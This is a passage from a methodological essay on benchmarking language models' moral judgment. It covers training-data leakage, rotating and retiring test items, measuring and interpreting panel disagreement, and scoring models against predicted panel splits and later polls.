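If the panel has read the same commentary as the model, leakage will instead make their answers agree more closely. Collecting the panel's answers in the first days of a dispute reduces both this problem and the effect of later changes in opinion.

#### Which methods still work

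The jump method works poorly for disputes because they have no resolution date. A dispute that began a month before the cutoff has left a month of commentary in the training data, and one that began a year before has left far more. Leakage therefore decreases gradually as start dates approach the cutoff, and there may be no jump to find. The method also needs many items. The estimate for GPT-5.5 used 399 questions, of which only 60 fell before the cutoff, while a moral test may have only 40 to 80 disputes in total.

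Comparison with an older model looks more promising. Evaluators could give the same briefings to a model released before any of the disputes began and see whether the newer model's advantage is greater on disputes it may have trained on. The briefings give both models the recent facts, which should remove much of the recency effect, but not all of it. For example, an older model may have little background on AI agents, even if a briefing describes one particular agent well.

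The comparison that exposed GPT-5.5 relied on ForecastBench's archive of forecasts made before the outcomes. Evaluators of moral judgment could build a similar archive by asking all current models about every new dispute within days and storing the answers. When they test a later model, they would have answers for comparison from models that could not have trained on the debate.

Removing names is a rougher check for leakage. Evaluators can give a model one briefing that names Character.AI and another that refers only to "a company that runs a chatbot service". If the verdict or the reasons change, the model may be using something it memorized about the case. An unchanged answer proves little, because the remaining details may still identify the company.

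### Finding leaked claims in an answer

Leakage can also show up in what a model writes. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) describes a way to find it in a model's explanation. A program splits the explanation into single claims and works out when each one first became public. A claim counts as leaked if it became public after the date the model is supposed to be answering from.

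The program then weights each claim by its influence. It gives the model many different subsets of the claims, asks for a new forecast each time, and averages how much adding a particular claim changes the forecast's score. This average is called the Shapley value. The leakage rate is the leaked claims' share of the total influence.

In one example, Qwen3.5-35B had to predict, as of 1 September 2018, whether Elon Musk would face sanctions for a tweet about buying out Tesla. Its explanation contained seven claims. Three concerned events in August, such as the tweet. Three described a settlement with the stock-market regulator, which the model dated to late August, although a search showed that it came on 29 September. The last was that Musk had to pay a $20 million fine, which revealed the outcome. Leaked claims carried 46 percent of the influence on the model's answer.

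Zhang and colleagues tested three models on questions that resolved after every model's cutoff and measured a leakage rate of 0.2 to 0.6 percent, so there were few false alarms. On older questions the rate was 1.0 to 5.2 percent, even though the models were instructed to use nothing from after the given date.

For a moral dispute, this method would catch leaked facts. If a model answering as of 1 October 2026 mentions that attorneys general objected to the sale of Character.AI's chats, the claim can be dated and is obviously leaked. But moral answers also contain claims such as "users did not expect a stranger to own their conversations" or "a company should ask before it sells them". The method sorts claims into nine types, from definitions and measurements to events and their consequences. All nine are factual, so none covers a claim about what someone ought to do.

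Evaluators could try to detect leakage by checking when an argument was first published, but this could penalize a model for good reasoning if it reached the argument independently. An unusual argument in the same form as in a well-known article is a stronger sign of leakage, though still weaker evidence than a date.

Leakage is hard to detect in generally worded statements, even on factual tasks. When asked to rank health-care stocks as of December 2019, Qwen3.5-35B used information about the pandemic that followed. A checker without web search removed the most explicit claims but missed a reference to a "vaccine development catalyst", apparently because it read like a general remark about the market. The model's ranking stayed nearly perfect. Moral answers contain many general statements, so a low measured leakage rate would be weak evidence that they are free of leakage.

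Leakage was somewhat less of a problem in court cases. When Qwen3.5-35B predicted the rulings in 100 cases, its leakage rate was 11.7 percent, compared with 26.0 percent for stock rankings and 58.5 percent for basketball salaries. When it removed the leaked claims it could identify, its accuracy on the rulings barely changed, from 0.815 to 0.813. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older precedents already contain most of the information the model needs. Moral disputes also draw on old arguments, so leaked facts may matter less in them than in predictions about markets. But leakage can still be severe in individual cases. In an appeal over disability benefits, all five claims in one explanation described the court's decision, which came after the date the model was given.

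### How items age

An item can become contaminated for later models while staying clean for earlier ones. The dispute over Character.AI's chats, for example, will still be a clean item in ten years for a model whose weights were final before October 2026, if nobody updates the model or lets it search the web.

How soon that happens depends on the gap between a model's cutoff and its release. If developers stop collecting data ten months before release, models released up to ten months after a dispute began may still be clean, but a two-month gap shortens that window to two months. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had a stated cutoff ten months earlier. Qwen3.5-35B has a documented cutoff of "2026", and its weights came out on 24 February of that year, so its gap was less than two months. MiniMax M3 falls in between: its cutoff was in January 2026, and Android Developers' *Changelog* (2026),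 which records updates to a coding benchmark, lists it as a new model on 8 July.

Three models don't establish a trend, but they fit Paleka and colleagues' observation that cutoffs are moving closer to release dates. If writing a briefing and recruiting a panel takes a month, a two-month gap between cutoff and release leaves very little time to use the item on new models. Under the stricter rule that a dispute must begin after the model's release, every new model needs new disputes.

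Publishing an item makes leakage worse, because the briefing and the panel's answers then start to circulate too. Zhang and Stadie reanalysed an experiment in which other researchers added benchmark questions and answers to a model's training data. One copy raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point, 16 copies by about 21 points, and 256 copies by about 40. A popular test that people quote on forums and copy into public datasets could easily reach the higher copy counts.

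### Replacing and retiring items

*LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark designed to limit leakage. It tests models on mathematics, coding, data analysis and other tasks that have objectively correct answers, and takes some of its material from recent competitions, papers and news articles. Under the original plan, each monthly update replaces about a sixth of the 1,000 questions, starting with the oldest and easiest tasks, so the whole set is replaced in roughly six months. The organizers wait a month before publishing new questions, which keeps about a sixth of the set private at any time. To limit the work, they rank only 40 to 50 models at a time.

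The organizers may not have kept up that pace in public. According to SourcePulse's *LiveBench by LiveBench*, a summary of the project's software page, the most recent public questions date from November 2024, but the organizers may be keeping more of the newer questions private.

Evaluators of moral judgment can choose among three methods or combine them.

| Method | What it prevents | What it leaves open | Main cost |
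|---|---|---|---|
| Private set | The briefings and panel answers spreading online | Models can still train on the public debate | Outsiders can't check the briefings for bias |
| Rolling replacement | The whole set growing old together | Older items remain exposed until their turn | A steady supply of new disputes and panels |
| Retirement dates | Old items counting towards newer models' scores | New items still have to come from somewhere | The usable set shrinks |

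Keeping a test set private works less well for moral disputes than for mathematics problems. A model has nowhere to learn the solution to a new, unpublished problem, but newspapers will cover a dispute whether or not the test set is published. Testing a commercial model also usually means sending the briefings to its developer's servers, so the set isn't completely private.

Replacing old test questions is also harder for moral disputes. LiveBench's organizers can generate many of their tasks by program, for example by inserting spelling mistakes into new abstracts, and a program can mark the answers. *AntiLeakBench* (2024) automates the process further by writing questions about facts that changed after a model's cutoff. It mainly uses such questions because the knowledge they require is clear. The required knowledge is much harder to identify for tasks such as summarizing or writing code,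 and probably harder still for moral disputes.

Suppose a moral test has 80 disputes with five items each. Replacing a sixth of them every month would take about 13 new disputes a month, or 160 a year, each with its own briefing and panel answers. If evaluators count only disputes that began after a model's release, they would have 26 after two months. Assuming a success rate of 50 percent and, as before, a correlation of 0.3 between items on the same dispute, the standard error would be 6.5 percentage points. Collecting all 80 would lower it to 3.7 points but take about six months, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. Evaluators could publish an early score with a wide margin of error and update it as disputes accumulate.

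Evaluators could sensibly keep items private while they are in use, add new ones every month, and score each model only on disputes that arose after its training cutoff. Once an item predates the training cutoff of every model people still want to test, the evaluators would publish it with the panel's answers. Outsiders could then look for biased briefings, though too late to correct the scores already published. In the meantime, the evaluators could publish the sampling rule and a few example items for outsiders to examine.

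### Comparing scores from different years

Replacing items keeps a test clean but makes it hard to track progress. If the best model answers 60 percent of the items acceptably in 2027 and another answers 65 percent acceptably in 2028, the second model may be better or the 2028 disputes may be easier. LiveBench deliberately makes its set harder by replacing the easiest tasks first, so a model's score can fall between updates even if the model hasn't changed.

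Exam boards check whether a new exam is harder than the previous year's by repeating some questions, called anchor items. If the new students do as well on the anchors as the previous year's students did, but worse on the rest, the new questions are probably harder. With language models, the anchors are the oldest items in the new set, so they are the first to be contaminated.

Suppose the 2027 model succeeds on 60 percent of the anchors. The 2028 model, which has trained on the debates behind the anchors, succeeds on 75 percent of them and on 65 percent of the new items. Suppose also that the new items are exactly as hard as the anchors, so without leakage the 2028 model would have succeeded on 65 percent of both. The anchors then show a 15-point improvement, when the real one is 5 points. The new items also look 10 points harder than they are, and evaluators who adjust for this will overstate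 the newer model's score by 10 points. Keeping the anchors private would help only partly, because the debates behind them are public.

Evaluators can avoid this problem with an anchor model, a frozen model that they test on each year's new items. If it succeeds on 60 percent of the 2027 set and 55 percent of the 2028 set, the later set is about 5 points harder for that model. Leakage can't explain the difference, because the model's training ended before both sets. The estimate still mixes difficulty with recency, because the model's background information gets older each year, which may lower its score on new disputes even if they are no harder. Evaluators could measure this effect by using several anchor models with different cutoffs and replacing them one at a time.

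Evaluators who want to keep an old model as an anchor have to plan for it, because old models tend to disappear from tests. In July 2026, Android Developers archived Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same day it added their successors. Model developers also withdraw commercial models altogether. A model with downloadable weights is a safer anchor because evaluators can store and run it themselves.

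Changes in scoring can break a comparison even when the items stay the same. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records that in April 2026 the puzzle benchmark's organizers began comparing models with the median human on each level instead of the second-best. They also raised the maximum score per level from 1.0 to 1.15 times the human baseline. A model could gain points from either change without solving anything new. The marking rules of a moral test will probably change too, and evaluators who have stored every model's full answers can re-mark them under the new rules.

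## When the raters disagree

Panel members will disagree about controversies. If 60 of 100 people call the insurer's listening scheme wrong and 40 call it acceptable, the 40 may care less about privacy, or they may have skimmed the briefing. Evaluators need to know which before they score a model against the split.

### Four causes of disagreement

Raters can disagree because some were careless, because they understood the question differently, or because they have different values or beliefs about the facts. Evaluators should try to remove carelessness and unclear questions, which are faults in the test. Disagreements about facts and values are part of the controversy itself.

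*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gives evidence on how often each cause arises among experts. Its benchmark tests whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by a language model, with four researchers to each proposal, and then discussed their differences in pairs. A language model sorted the transcripts by the reason for the disagreement. The table groups the resulting categories under the four causes; the remaining 19 percent of disagreements had other reasons.

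| Cause | Example from the insurer's scheme | How to check | Share in TASTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | A rater misses that customers can refuse | Ask again | 17% |
| Ambiguous question | "Wrong" could mean immoral or worth banning | Ask clearer versions | 11% |
| Different beliefs about facts | Will people who refuse end up paying more? | Add or stipulate facts | 32% |
| Different values | How much privacy is a cheaper policy worth? | Compare groups under the same assumptions | 21% |

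More than a quarter of the ten researchers' disagreements came from misreading or unclear text. Differences in values would probably cause a larger share of the disagreements on a moral panel, because these researchers worked in the same field and wanted broadly similar things from a proposal.

Carelessness is the easiest to estimate. Suppose each rater gives an answer they don't mean with probability e, independently each time. Two answers from the same rater then differ with probability 2e(1 − e). If 18 percent of the panel switch when the evaluators repeat the question two days later, e is about 10 percent. Errors at that rate would make a unanimous panel look split 90–10 and a true split of 62.5 to 37.5 look like 60–40, so carelessness explains very little of the division over the insurer. The estimate will be too low if raters remember their first answers and repeat them.

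*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset that used a more direct check. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences by whether one followed from the other, and explained each label. In a second round, they judged whether each label and its explanation were valid. An annotator who rejects their own earlier explanation has probably made a mistake, but when the others accept an explanation for a label they didn't choose, that suggests real disagreement. On a moral panel, this check would catch someone who condemned the scheme because "customers can't refuse" when the briefing said they could.

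Evaluators can test for factual disagreement by asking all raters to assume the same fact. Suppose the panel initially splits 60–40 over whether the scheme is wrong. When everyone assumes that refusing will never cost a customer more, 30 percent call it wrong, and when everyone assumes that it will, 90 percent do. In that case, most of the original disagreement was about what the insurer would do next. If the split stays at 60–40 under both assumptions, disagreement about this fact is not the cause, though disagreement about another fact could be.

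The disagreement that remains after these checks is the best available estimate of disagreement over values, but it is rough. Raters may not really accept the assumption. Comparing groups helps only partly, because if people with chronic illnesses condemn the scheme more often than others, they may value medical privacy more, or they may know from experience how insurers behave.

### Krippendorff's alpha

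A raw agreement rate can mislead, because two raters who call nearly everything wrong will often agree by luck. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ.

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, which for two raters is the share of items on which they differ. Dₑ is the disagreement expected if the same ratings were shuffled at random among the items. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance-level agreement, and a negative value means less agreement than chance.

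Suppose two people judge ten disputes. Both say "wrong" on six and "acceptable" on two, and they differ on the other two, so Dₒ is 0.2. Of their 20 ratings, 14 are "wrong" and 6 are "acceptable". Dₑ, the probability that two ratings drawn at random differ, is 2 × 14 × 6/(20 × 19), or 0.44, and alpha is 1 − 0.2/0.44 = 0.55. If they had instead both said "wrong" on eight disputes and differed on two, they would still have agreed on 80 percent, but Dₑ would fall to 0.19 and alpha to −0.06. Only two ratings would be "acceptable", each on a different dispute, so there would be no evidence that the two people can agree on which disputes deserve that rating.

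Researchers who label text commonly aim for an alpha of at least 0.8. That target makes sense when each item has a correct label, but on a moral controversy a low alpha may reflect real disagreement among the raters.

In *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) used alpha to compare seven models on 10,826 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They picked posts from October 2022 to March 2023 so that, to the best of their knowledge, none would be in the models' training data. Each model could blame the poster, the other party, both or neither, or say it needed more information.

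GPT-4 came closest to the forum's top-voted verdicts, with an alpha of 0.34. Alpha between pairs of models ranged from −0.64 to 0.33. Most models agreed with themselves across repeated runs far more than they agreed with one another, so a model may consistently give a verdict that no other model gives. Alpha across repeated runs was 0.89 for Claude Haiku and 0.85 for GPT-4, but only 0.37 for Llama 2.

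The negative alphas are probably weak evidence about the models' moral views. Claude Haiku cleared the poster in 86.9 percent of cases, while Mistral did so in 7.6 percent and mostly blamed both parties or neither. Sachdeva and van Nuenen suspect that such tendencies explain Mistral's results. The published alpha for this pair, −0.64, is also lower than the formula for unordered labels allows. With those verdict frequencies, alpha could not fall below about −0.45 even if the two models never agreed. Numbering the five verdicts from 0 to 4 and treating the numbers as a scale gives about −0.63 for two models that answer independently. The software probably treated the labels as quantities. If so, all the published alphas, including GPT-4's 0.34, are only a rough guide.

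Another of their results doesn't depend on alpha. When more of the seven models judged the poster not at fault, a larger share of human commenters did too. The models are old, and three of them were small, but if the pattern holds for current models, evaluators could use disagreement among models to guess which new disputes will divide a panel, and recruit more raters for those.

### How models do as human agreement falls

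*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* studied this relationship directly, using posts from the same forum. The researchers started with 22,451 dilemmas from July to December 2024, after the training cutoff of the GPT models they tested. Because developers train models heavily on Reddit, the researchers also had GPT-4o-mini disguise each post by retelling it without the forum's jargon and layout. They then asked the model three times whether each retelling seemed to come from the forum. They kept the 7.2 percent that it never flagged, which left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgments of "acceptable" or "unacceptable".

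Evaluators who have only old disputes could disguise them, but this is weaker protection than using disputes from after the training cutoff. GPT-4o-mini may fail to recognize the forum a story came from even if it, or another model, was trained on that story. Rewriting also changes the test, because people judged the original posts while the models judged the retellings. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* found that this kind of rewording can change a model's verdict.

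For each dilemma, the researchers asked a model for a verdict as many times as there were human judgments, then compared the share of "acceptable" verdicts from the model with the share from people. The average gap was about 0.25 for the GPT models, 0.28 for the Claude models, and 0.22 when ten models took turns answering. Gaps were small where at least 90 percent of people agreed. Where people split almost evenly, the gap rose to about 0.34 for the GPT models and 0.3 for the group of ten. A gap of 0.34 on an even split means the model gave the same answer about 84 percent of the time, and that answer was usually "acceptable".

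Even a model with exactly the same mix of opinions as the commenters would show some gap. With 32 judgments on each side, which is the average per dilemma, chance alone produces a gap of roughly 0.1 when opinion is evenly split and a smaller one when people agree. Chance therefore explains part of the increase, but not most of it.

A model that gives the same verdict on repeated runs may still be judging well, even when raters are evenly divided. A thoughtful person who reads about such a dilemma usually reaches one verdict and gives the same one the next day. Repeated runs measure how firm a model's verdict is, and there is no obvious reason why that firmness should match the spread of opinion among strangers. The gap matters more if the model gives users no hint that others see the case differently, since they normally read one answer rather than thirty.

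The models also cited a narrower range of values than people did. Ten values, led by autonomy, care and well-being, accounted for 81.6 percent of the models' mentions, while people's ten most common values accounted for 35.2 percent of theirs. When the researchers gave the models sets of values drawn at random from those people had cited on similar topics, the average gap fell from 0.22 to 0.08. But those values came from the same commenters whose verdicts the models had to match, so the improvement shows that models can use information about a panel but is much weaker evidence that their own judgment got better.

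### The ceiling that disagreement sets

If a panel splits 60–40, no single verdict can match a randomly chosen member more than 60 percent of the time. Mixing verdicts doesn't help. A model that answers "wrong" with probability q matches a random member with probability

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q,

which is highest, at 0.6, when q is 1. A model that copies the panel's split, with q at 0.6, matches only 52 percent of the time. So does one panel member compared with another.

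| Panel's split | Always giving the majority verdict | Copying the split |
|---|---|---|
| 90–10 | 90% | 82% |
| 75–25 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 60–40 | 60% | 52% |
| 50–50 | 50% | 50% |

An agreement rate is hard to interpret without this ceiling. If half the items split 90–10 and the other half 60–40, the ceiling is 75 percent, and the average panel member agrees with another 67 percent of the time. A model that scores 72 percent is close to the maximum. It also scores higher than the average panel member, but only because it has learned what most people think.

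TASTE shows how much the choice of items affects the human benchmark. Before discussion, researchers agreed with colleagues outside their discussion pair on which of two proposals was better 53 percent of the time. After discussion, agreement was 68 percent among those who reported strong confidence but 49 percent over all judgments, so discussion alone does not explain the higher figure. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs that one confident researcher had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale, and limited how often any proposal could appear. They estimate human agreement on the resulting 92 pairs at 77 percent.

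Filtering out cases where raters disagree makes sense for a test of research judgment, where clear cases are the ones worth learning from, but it would remove most of the controversies from a test of moral judgment. Evaluators can still have raters discuss their answers to uncover misreadings, as long as they store the answers from before the discussion. Raters who agree afterward may do so because one of them is more persuasive.

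The 77 percent figure estimates how well people do, and a model could score higher. If labels and check scores came from the same mix of opinion, and every pair of proposals divided opinion in the same proportion, 77 percent agreement between two people would imply a split of about 87–13. A model that always picked the majority's favourite would then score 87 percent. Baig and colleagues also estimate human agreement at 83 percent using only pairs that another researcher had scored in full, but this covers just 50 of the 92 pairs.

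The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60 percent, with a margin of error of about ten points, and nearly all the others were within the range of chance. Fable 5 scored 69 percent on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, which implies it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. Researchers and models were told not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models seem to have focused on it anyway. That could explain the low score on the 18 pairs, because a model that consistently applies the wrong criterion can do worse than chance. With so few pairs, bad luck could also explain it.

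A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objects that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, which seems too little to form a considered opinion. The schedule did allow roughly six minutes for reading and four for discussion. A panel given six minutes to read a briefing on an unfamiliar dispute will have the same problem, so low agreement among its members may reflect the time limit.

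### Opinions that have not settled

People have had decades to decide what they think about capital punishment, but few had an opinion on whether a bankrupt chatbot company may sell its users' conversations until someone asked them. Many will form their opinion on the spot.

Survey researchers have long known that such answers can be unstable. The political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 that when the same Americans answered the same policy questions two years apart, only about 13 in 20 took the same side on a typical question, where chance alone would give 10. Those were established issues and the interval was long, so the result does not measure how fast opinion settles on a new dispute. It does suggest that an apparent split between two camps comes partly from people who are individually unsure.

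Party cues add to the problem because they tend to arrive late. The psychologist Geoffrey Cohen found in 2003 that students judged a welfare policy mainly on its content when they didn't know which party supported it, but followed their own party when they did. Politicians may not have taken sides in the first week of a dispute, so a panel surveyed then answers more or less on the merits, while one surveyed two months later may answer partly along party lines. The later panel's opinions may be more stable without being better considered.

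The facts change as well. Someone who judged the Character.AI sale in mid-October 2026 could not know that the company would later exclude data from the accounts of users under 18. If that person was more critical than a rater in December, they may have shared the later rater's values but had less information.

Evaluators can measure these changes by asking the same panel again, say after six weeks:

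1. Half the original panel answers again from the original briefing. Changes in this half come from reflection, from news coverage or from chance.
2. The other half answers from an updated briefing. The difference between the halves estimates the effect of giving people the new facts.
3. A fresh group, which has never seen the item, answers from the original briefing. If it differs from the first half, then taking part in the first round may itself have affected people's answers.

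Comparing the halves will not completely separate facts from opinion, because members who follow the news will already know some of what the updated briefing says. Evaluators should also track each member's answers. If 15 people in a panel of 100 switch from "wrong" to "acceptable" and 15 others switch the other way, the split is unchanged even though 30 people changed their minds.

The first round is still the one to compare with a frozen model, and the later rounds can measure uncertainty. If the panel's ratings shift by eight points in six weeks and two models differ by three points, that difference means very little.

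### Majority labels, distributions and juries

Most existing tests reduce a panel to its majority verdict. This is simple, and fine for items on which nearly everyone agrees. But it treats a 51–49 split the same as a 99–1 split. If the population is divided 51–49, a second panel of 100 would return the opposite majority about four times in ten, so a model could lose points just because of which panel was drawn.

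Keeping the full distribution of the panel's answers avoids this, and evaluators can score a model's estimate of that distribution directly. But the distribution doesn't show who gave which answer. An even split can mean that everyone is torn, or that two groups are each nearly unanimous on opposite sides. Asking the same raters again distinguishes the two cases, because people who are torn will change their answers more often.

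Early work on the problem collected more ratings and recorded who gave them. For DICES, a 2023 dataset on chatbot safety, large and demographically varied groups rated each conversation. *Jury Learning*, a 2022 method by Mitchell Gordon and colleagues, let a developer choose the makeup of a jury. A model predicted how individual raters with the chosen backgrounds would answer, and the system returned the jury's median answer. The developer therefore had to state whose opinions counted, a choice that goes unnoticed when a majority vote sets the label.

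To see how much that choice matters, suppose 80 of 100 panel members are healthy and 20 have a chronic illness. Half of the healthy members and 80 percent of the ill ones call the insurer's scheme wrong, so the overall figure is 56 percent. If the evaluators give both groups equal weight because ill customers have more at stake, the figure rises to 65 percent. Neither figure is the correct one, so evaluators should choose the weights before they see any answers and publish the results for each group.

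The latest Learning with Disagreements competition, which Leonardelli and colleagues organized in 2025, tested how well systems predict disagreement among raters. Fifteen teams predicted either the distribution of answers or the answers of individual raters, on datasets about sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and whether one sentence follows from another. None of the datasets concerned moral judgment. The three best systems all predicted individual answers first, then added them up to get the distribution. Examples of a rater's earlier answers helped systems built on large language models a lot. Age, gender and similar details had little effect on those systems, although one team with a smaller model benefited from nationality and ethnicity.

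Individual raters were hard to predict when there were many of them. On the irony data, which had 506 raters, the best system was wrong about an individual's answer 28.9 percent of the time, compared with 31.6 percent for always guessing the most common answer. No other team did significantly better than that guess. Every rater in the test had also appeared in the training data, but for a new dispute evaluators would want predictions about new people as well as new questions. This is a reason to be sceptical of simulated juries for new disputes, and for now evaluators should recruit real juries instead.

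### Experts or the public

The case for an expert panel is that moral questions can be difficult, and people who have studied them should be better at noticing distinctions and inconsistencies. A bankruptcy lawyer, for example, knows what a court can order a buyer to do, while most people would have to guess. Experts may also be more willing to read the source documents. If the panel's answers are to serve as a standard, it seems better to get them from people who have thought about the subject for more than a few minutes.

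But people who know a lot about ethics may not give much better verdicts than others. In Kilov and colleagues' experiment, online raters did not prefer philosophers' analyses to the public's. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2012 that the order in which professional philosophers read moral scenarios affected their verdicts about as much as it affected other people's. Experts are also a small and unusual group, and the ones who know most about a new dispute have often taken a public position on it. The raters in TASTE also disagreed, though they had between six months and four years of experience in the field.

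A public panel has a different claim to authority, because the people who will live with the insurer's scheme have some right to a say in whether it is acceptable, whatever their qualifications. This argument is stronger for judging whether the people affected would tolerate a model's verdicts than for judging whether the verdicts are correct, since both the public and the experts of the time have been confidently wrong about moral questions before.

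Evaluators can give experts and the public different jobs. Experts can check the facts in a briefing and answer the factual questions on which the panel's verdicts depend. Baig and colleagues recommend keeping raters to their narrow areas of expertise, since much of the disagreement came from differing expectations about how techniques would perform. A random sample of the public, with extra members from the groups most affected, can then give the verdicts. If evaluators also want experts' verdicts, they should report them separately, as Terwiesch and Meincke did with their three groups of raters. A simple average across 18 experts and 100 members of the public would mostly reflect the public, while weighting the two groups equally would give each expert more than five times the influence of each member of the public.

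## Scoring verdicts when no answer is known

Even a well-chosen panel can't establish whether the insurer's scheme is wrong, so evaluators have to score a model's verdict against something else. They could use the distribution of the panel's answers, a later event such as a court ruling, the opinion of later generations, or a score computed by comparing respondents' answers with one another. All four give exact numbers, but none measures whether the verdict was right.

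### Predicting the panel's answers

The evaluators give the model the briefing, then ask it separately for its own verdict and for a prediction of what share of the panel will give each answer. They score only the prediction.

Suppose the panel can answer "wrong", "acceptable" or "not sure", and its 100 members split 55–30–15. If the model predicted a 65–25–10 split, its squared distance from the panel is 0.10² + 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.015. A smaller distance is better. The table compares some alternatives.

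| Prediction | Wrong / acceptable / not sure | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| The model's | 65 / 25 / 10 | 0.015 |
| Average split on earlier disputes | 50 / 35 / 15 | 0.005 |
| Equal shares | 33 / 33 / 33 | 0.082 |
| Everyone says "wrong" | 100 / 0 / 0 | 0.315 |

A model's score means little unless it beats a baseline that ignores the briefing and predicts the average split on earlier disputes. Here the baseline does better than the model, so the model's small distance of 0.015 is no evidence that it understood the dispute. No model should be expected to score zero, because sampling error in a panel of 100 adds about 0.006 to the distance on average.

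Squaring the distance makes this a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its actual estimate. To see why, take a question with only two answers. Let q be the probability that a random panel member says "wrong", and p the probability that the model states. The expected squared error is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term doesn't depend on p, so the error is smallest when p equals q. If the differences weren't squared, a model that expected a 60–40 split would do best by stating 100 percent. Similarly, always giving the majority verdict matches more panel members than copying the split does.

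Evaluators should ask the model directly what share of people would give each verdict. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites earlier work showing that models describe a group's distribution of answers better than they simulate its members one at a time. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* measured its large gaps from repeated verdicts, so the same models might have predicted the split fairly well if asked.

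#### Would perfect prediction show moral reasoning?

The score measures how well a model predicts what these people will say after reading this text. According to one argument, prediction could also show an ability to reason morally. A system that could predict what moral beliefs people would hold after seeing different information would have to work out which considerations would move them and how far, so it would be capable of moral reasoning at least as good as theirs. It might still not care about the conclusions. A test of this ability would use strange situations and judges with varied education and worldviews, so that the model couldn't rely on known opinions.

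The argument depends on the part about different information, which evaluators can build into the test. Half the panel reads the ordinary briefing, and the other half also learns that the insurer plans to raise premiums for customers who refuse. Suppose 55 percent of the first half and 75 percent of the second call the scheme wrong. A model that predicts 60 and 62 percent is close on the first figure but misses almost all of the new fact's effect. General knowledge of how people feel about insurers would help the model much less in predicting that effect than in predicting the first figure.

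The main objection is that a perfect predictor also reproduces people's errors. A perfect predictor of white opinion in South Carolina in 1850 would have predicted approval of slavery. Similarly, if evaluators add a sinister photograph of a microphone but no relevant fact, and condemnation rises by ten points, a perfect predictor must predict that rise. If most of the panel overlooks an important consideration, the model has to predict the oversight, and its score will be the same whether it can identify the oversight or makes the same one.

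The objection seems decisive against treating the prediction as a verdict. Still, a model that predicts the effects of many unfamiliar facts probably represents the considerations people respond to. This is evidence of an ability that the model may or may not use in reaching its own verdict.

### Waiting for a ruling, a vote or a poll

Evaluators can also turn the dispute into a forecasting question. For the pending hearing on the Character.AI sale, they could ask a model for the probability that the court will approve the transfer of chats without requiring users' consent. A forecast of 85 percent would get a Brier score of 0.0225 if that happens and 0.7225 if it doesn't.

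Scoring a model against the court's decision measures how well it predicts a bankruptcy judge. In the 23andMe case, where the court approved the sale, a model that thought the sale wrong but approval likely would have scored better than one that lowered its forecast because it disapproved. This scoring therefore rewards a model for keeping its moral view out of its answer. A court can also decide a case on a procedural point unrelated to the moral dispute, and a legislative vote may depend on party discipline.

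A later opinion poll comes closer because a pollster can ask people the moral question itself, though the poll still measures only what people think on a given date. It has an advantage over a panel that the evaluators recruit, because the pollster chose the question and the sample without any model's score in mind. Researchers have tested for several years whether models can predict such polls, including polls on issues that arose after the models were trained.

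#### The war in Ukraine

In *Demonstrations of the Potential of AI-based Political Issue Polling*, Sanders, Ulinich and Schneier (2023) simulated a large American survey from autumn 2022 with GPT-3.5, a model whose training data ended in September 2021. They told the model to write a letter to the editor as a person of a given age, gender, race and ideology, and to rate that person's position numerically. They collected 56,000 answers on seven issues for about $18.

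The simulation did well on familiar issues. Its average answers for the five ideological groups correlated with the real ones at 0.97 for approval of the Supreme Court and 0.98 for a total ban on abortion. It was much worse at reproducing differences by age and gender. For instance, it did not show that older people feel safer around the police.

The survey also asked whether the United States should stay out of the war that began with Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Real respondents supported involvement almost uniformly, with little difference between left and right. The simulation showed much lower support and strongly predicted that very liberal people would be opposed. One simulated liberal wrote that the country should not act as the world's police force.

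That would have been a reasonable guess about a war like the one in Iraq, but the model applied a familiar argument to a dispute it didn't fit. Changed questions can expose this kind of mistake. However, the researchers gave the model only the year and the name of the invasion, so it had no information about the reported atrocities or President Biden's support for Ukraine. The experiment shows that an old model guessed badly without the facts, but it doesn't show how the model would have done with a briefing.

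#### Newer work on simulated respondents

Morris (2025), in *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, compared simulated answers with a poll of 1,500 Americans from June 2025. Morris wrote the report for Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the result. The best of the OpenAI models tested, GPT-4o-mini, was off by an average of four percentage points on approval of Donald Trump. It did far worse on a question about limiting local zoning rules to allow more housing, which Morris chose as new to the model.

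| | Limit zoning rules | Keep them | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real respondents | 28% | 43% | 29% |
| Simulated respondents | 59% | 41% | 0% |

The simulation is still wrong when the undecided are left out, since only 39 percent of the people with an opinion favoured limiting the rules. Novelty probably doesn't explain the error, because Americans had argued about zoning for decades and the question's main new element was a political label, the "Abundance Agenda". Morris notes that the issue lacks clear party lines, which may have mattered more. Whatever the cause, predicting no undecided people would be a serious fault in a test on new controversies, where many people have yet to form an opinion.

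*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (Bafna, MacComas and colleagues, 2026) reports the best prospective test so far. The researchers registered GPT-4.1's predictions on 8 July 2026, before an annual survey of the Baltimore area began. They gave the model the background and 258 earlier answers of each of 1,271 people who had taken the 2025 survey, and had it answer 22 questions that were not in that survey as each person would. Then 1,161 real residents answered the same questions.

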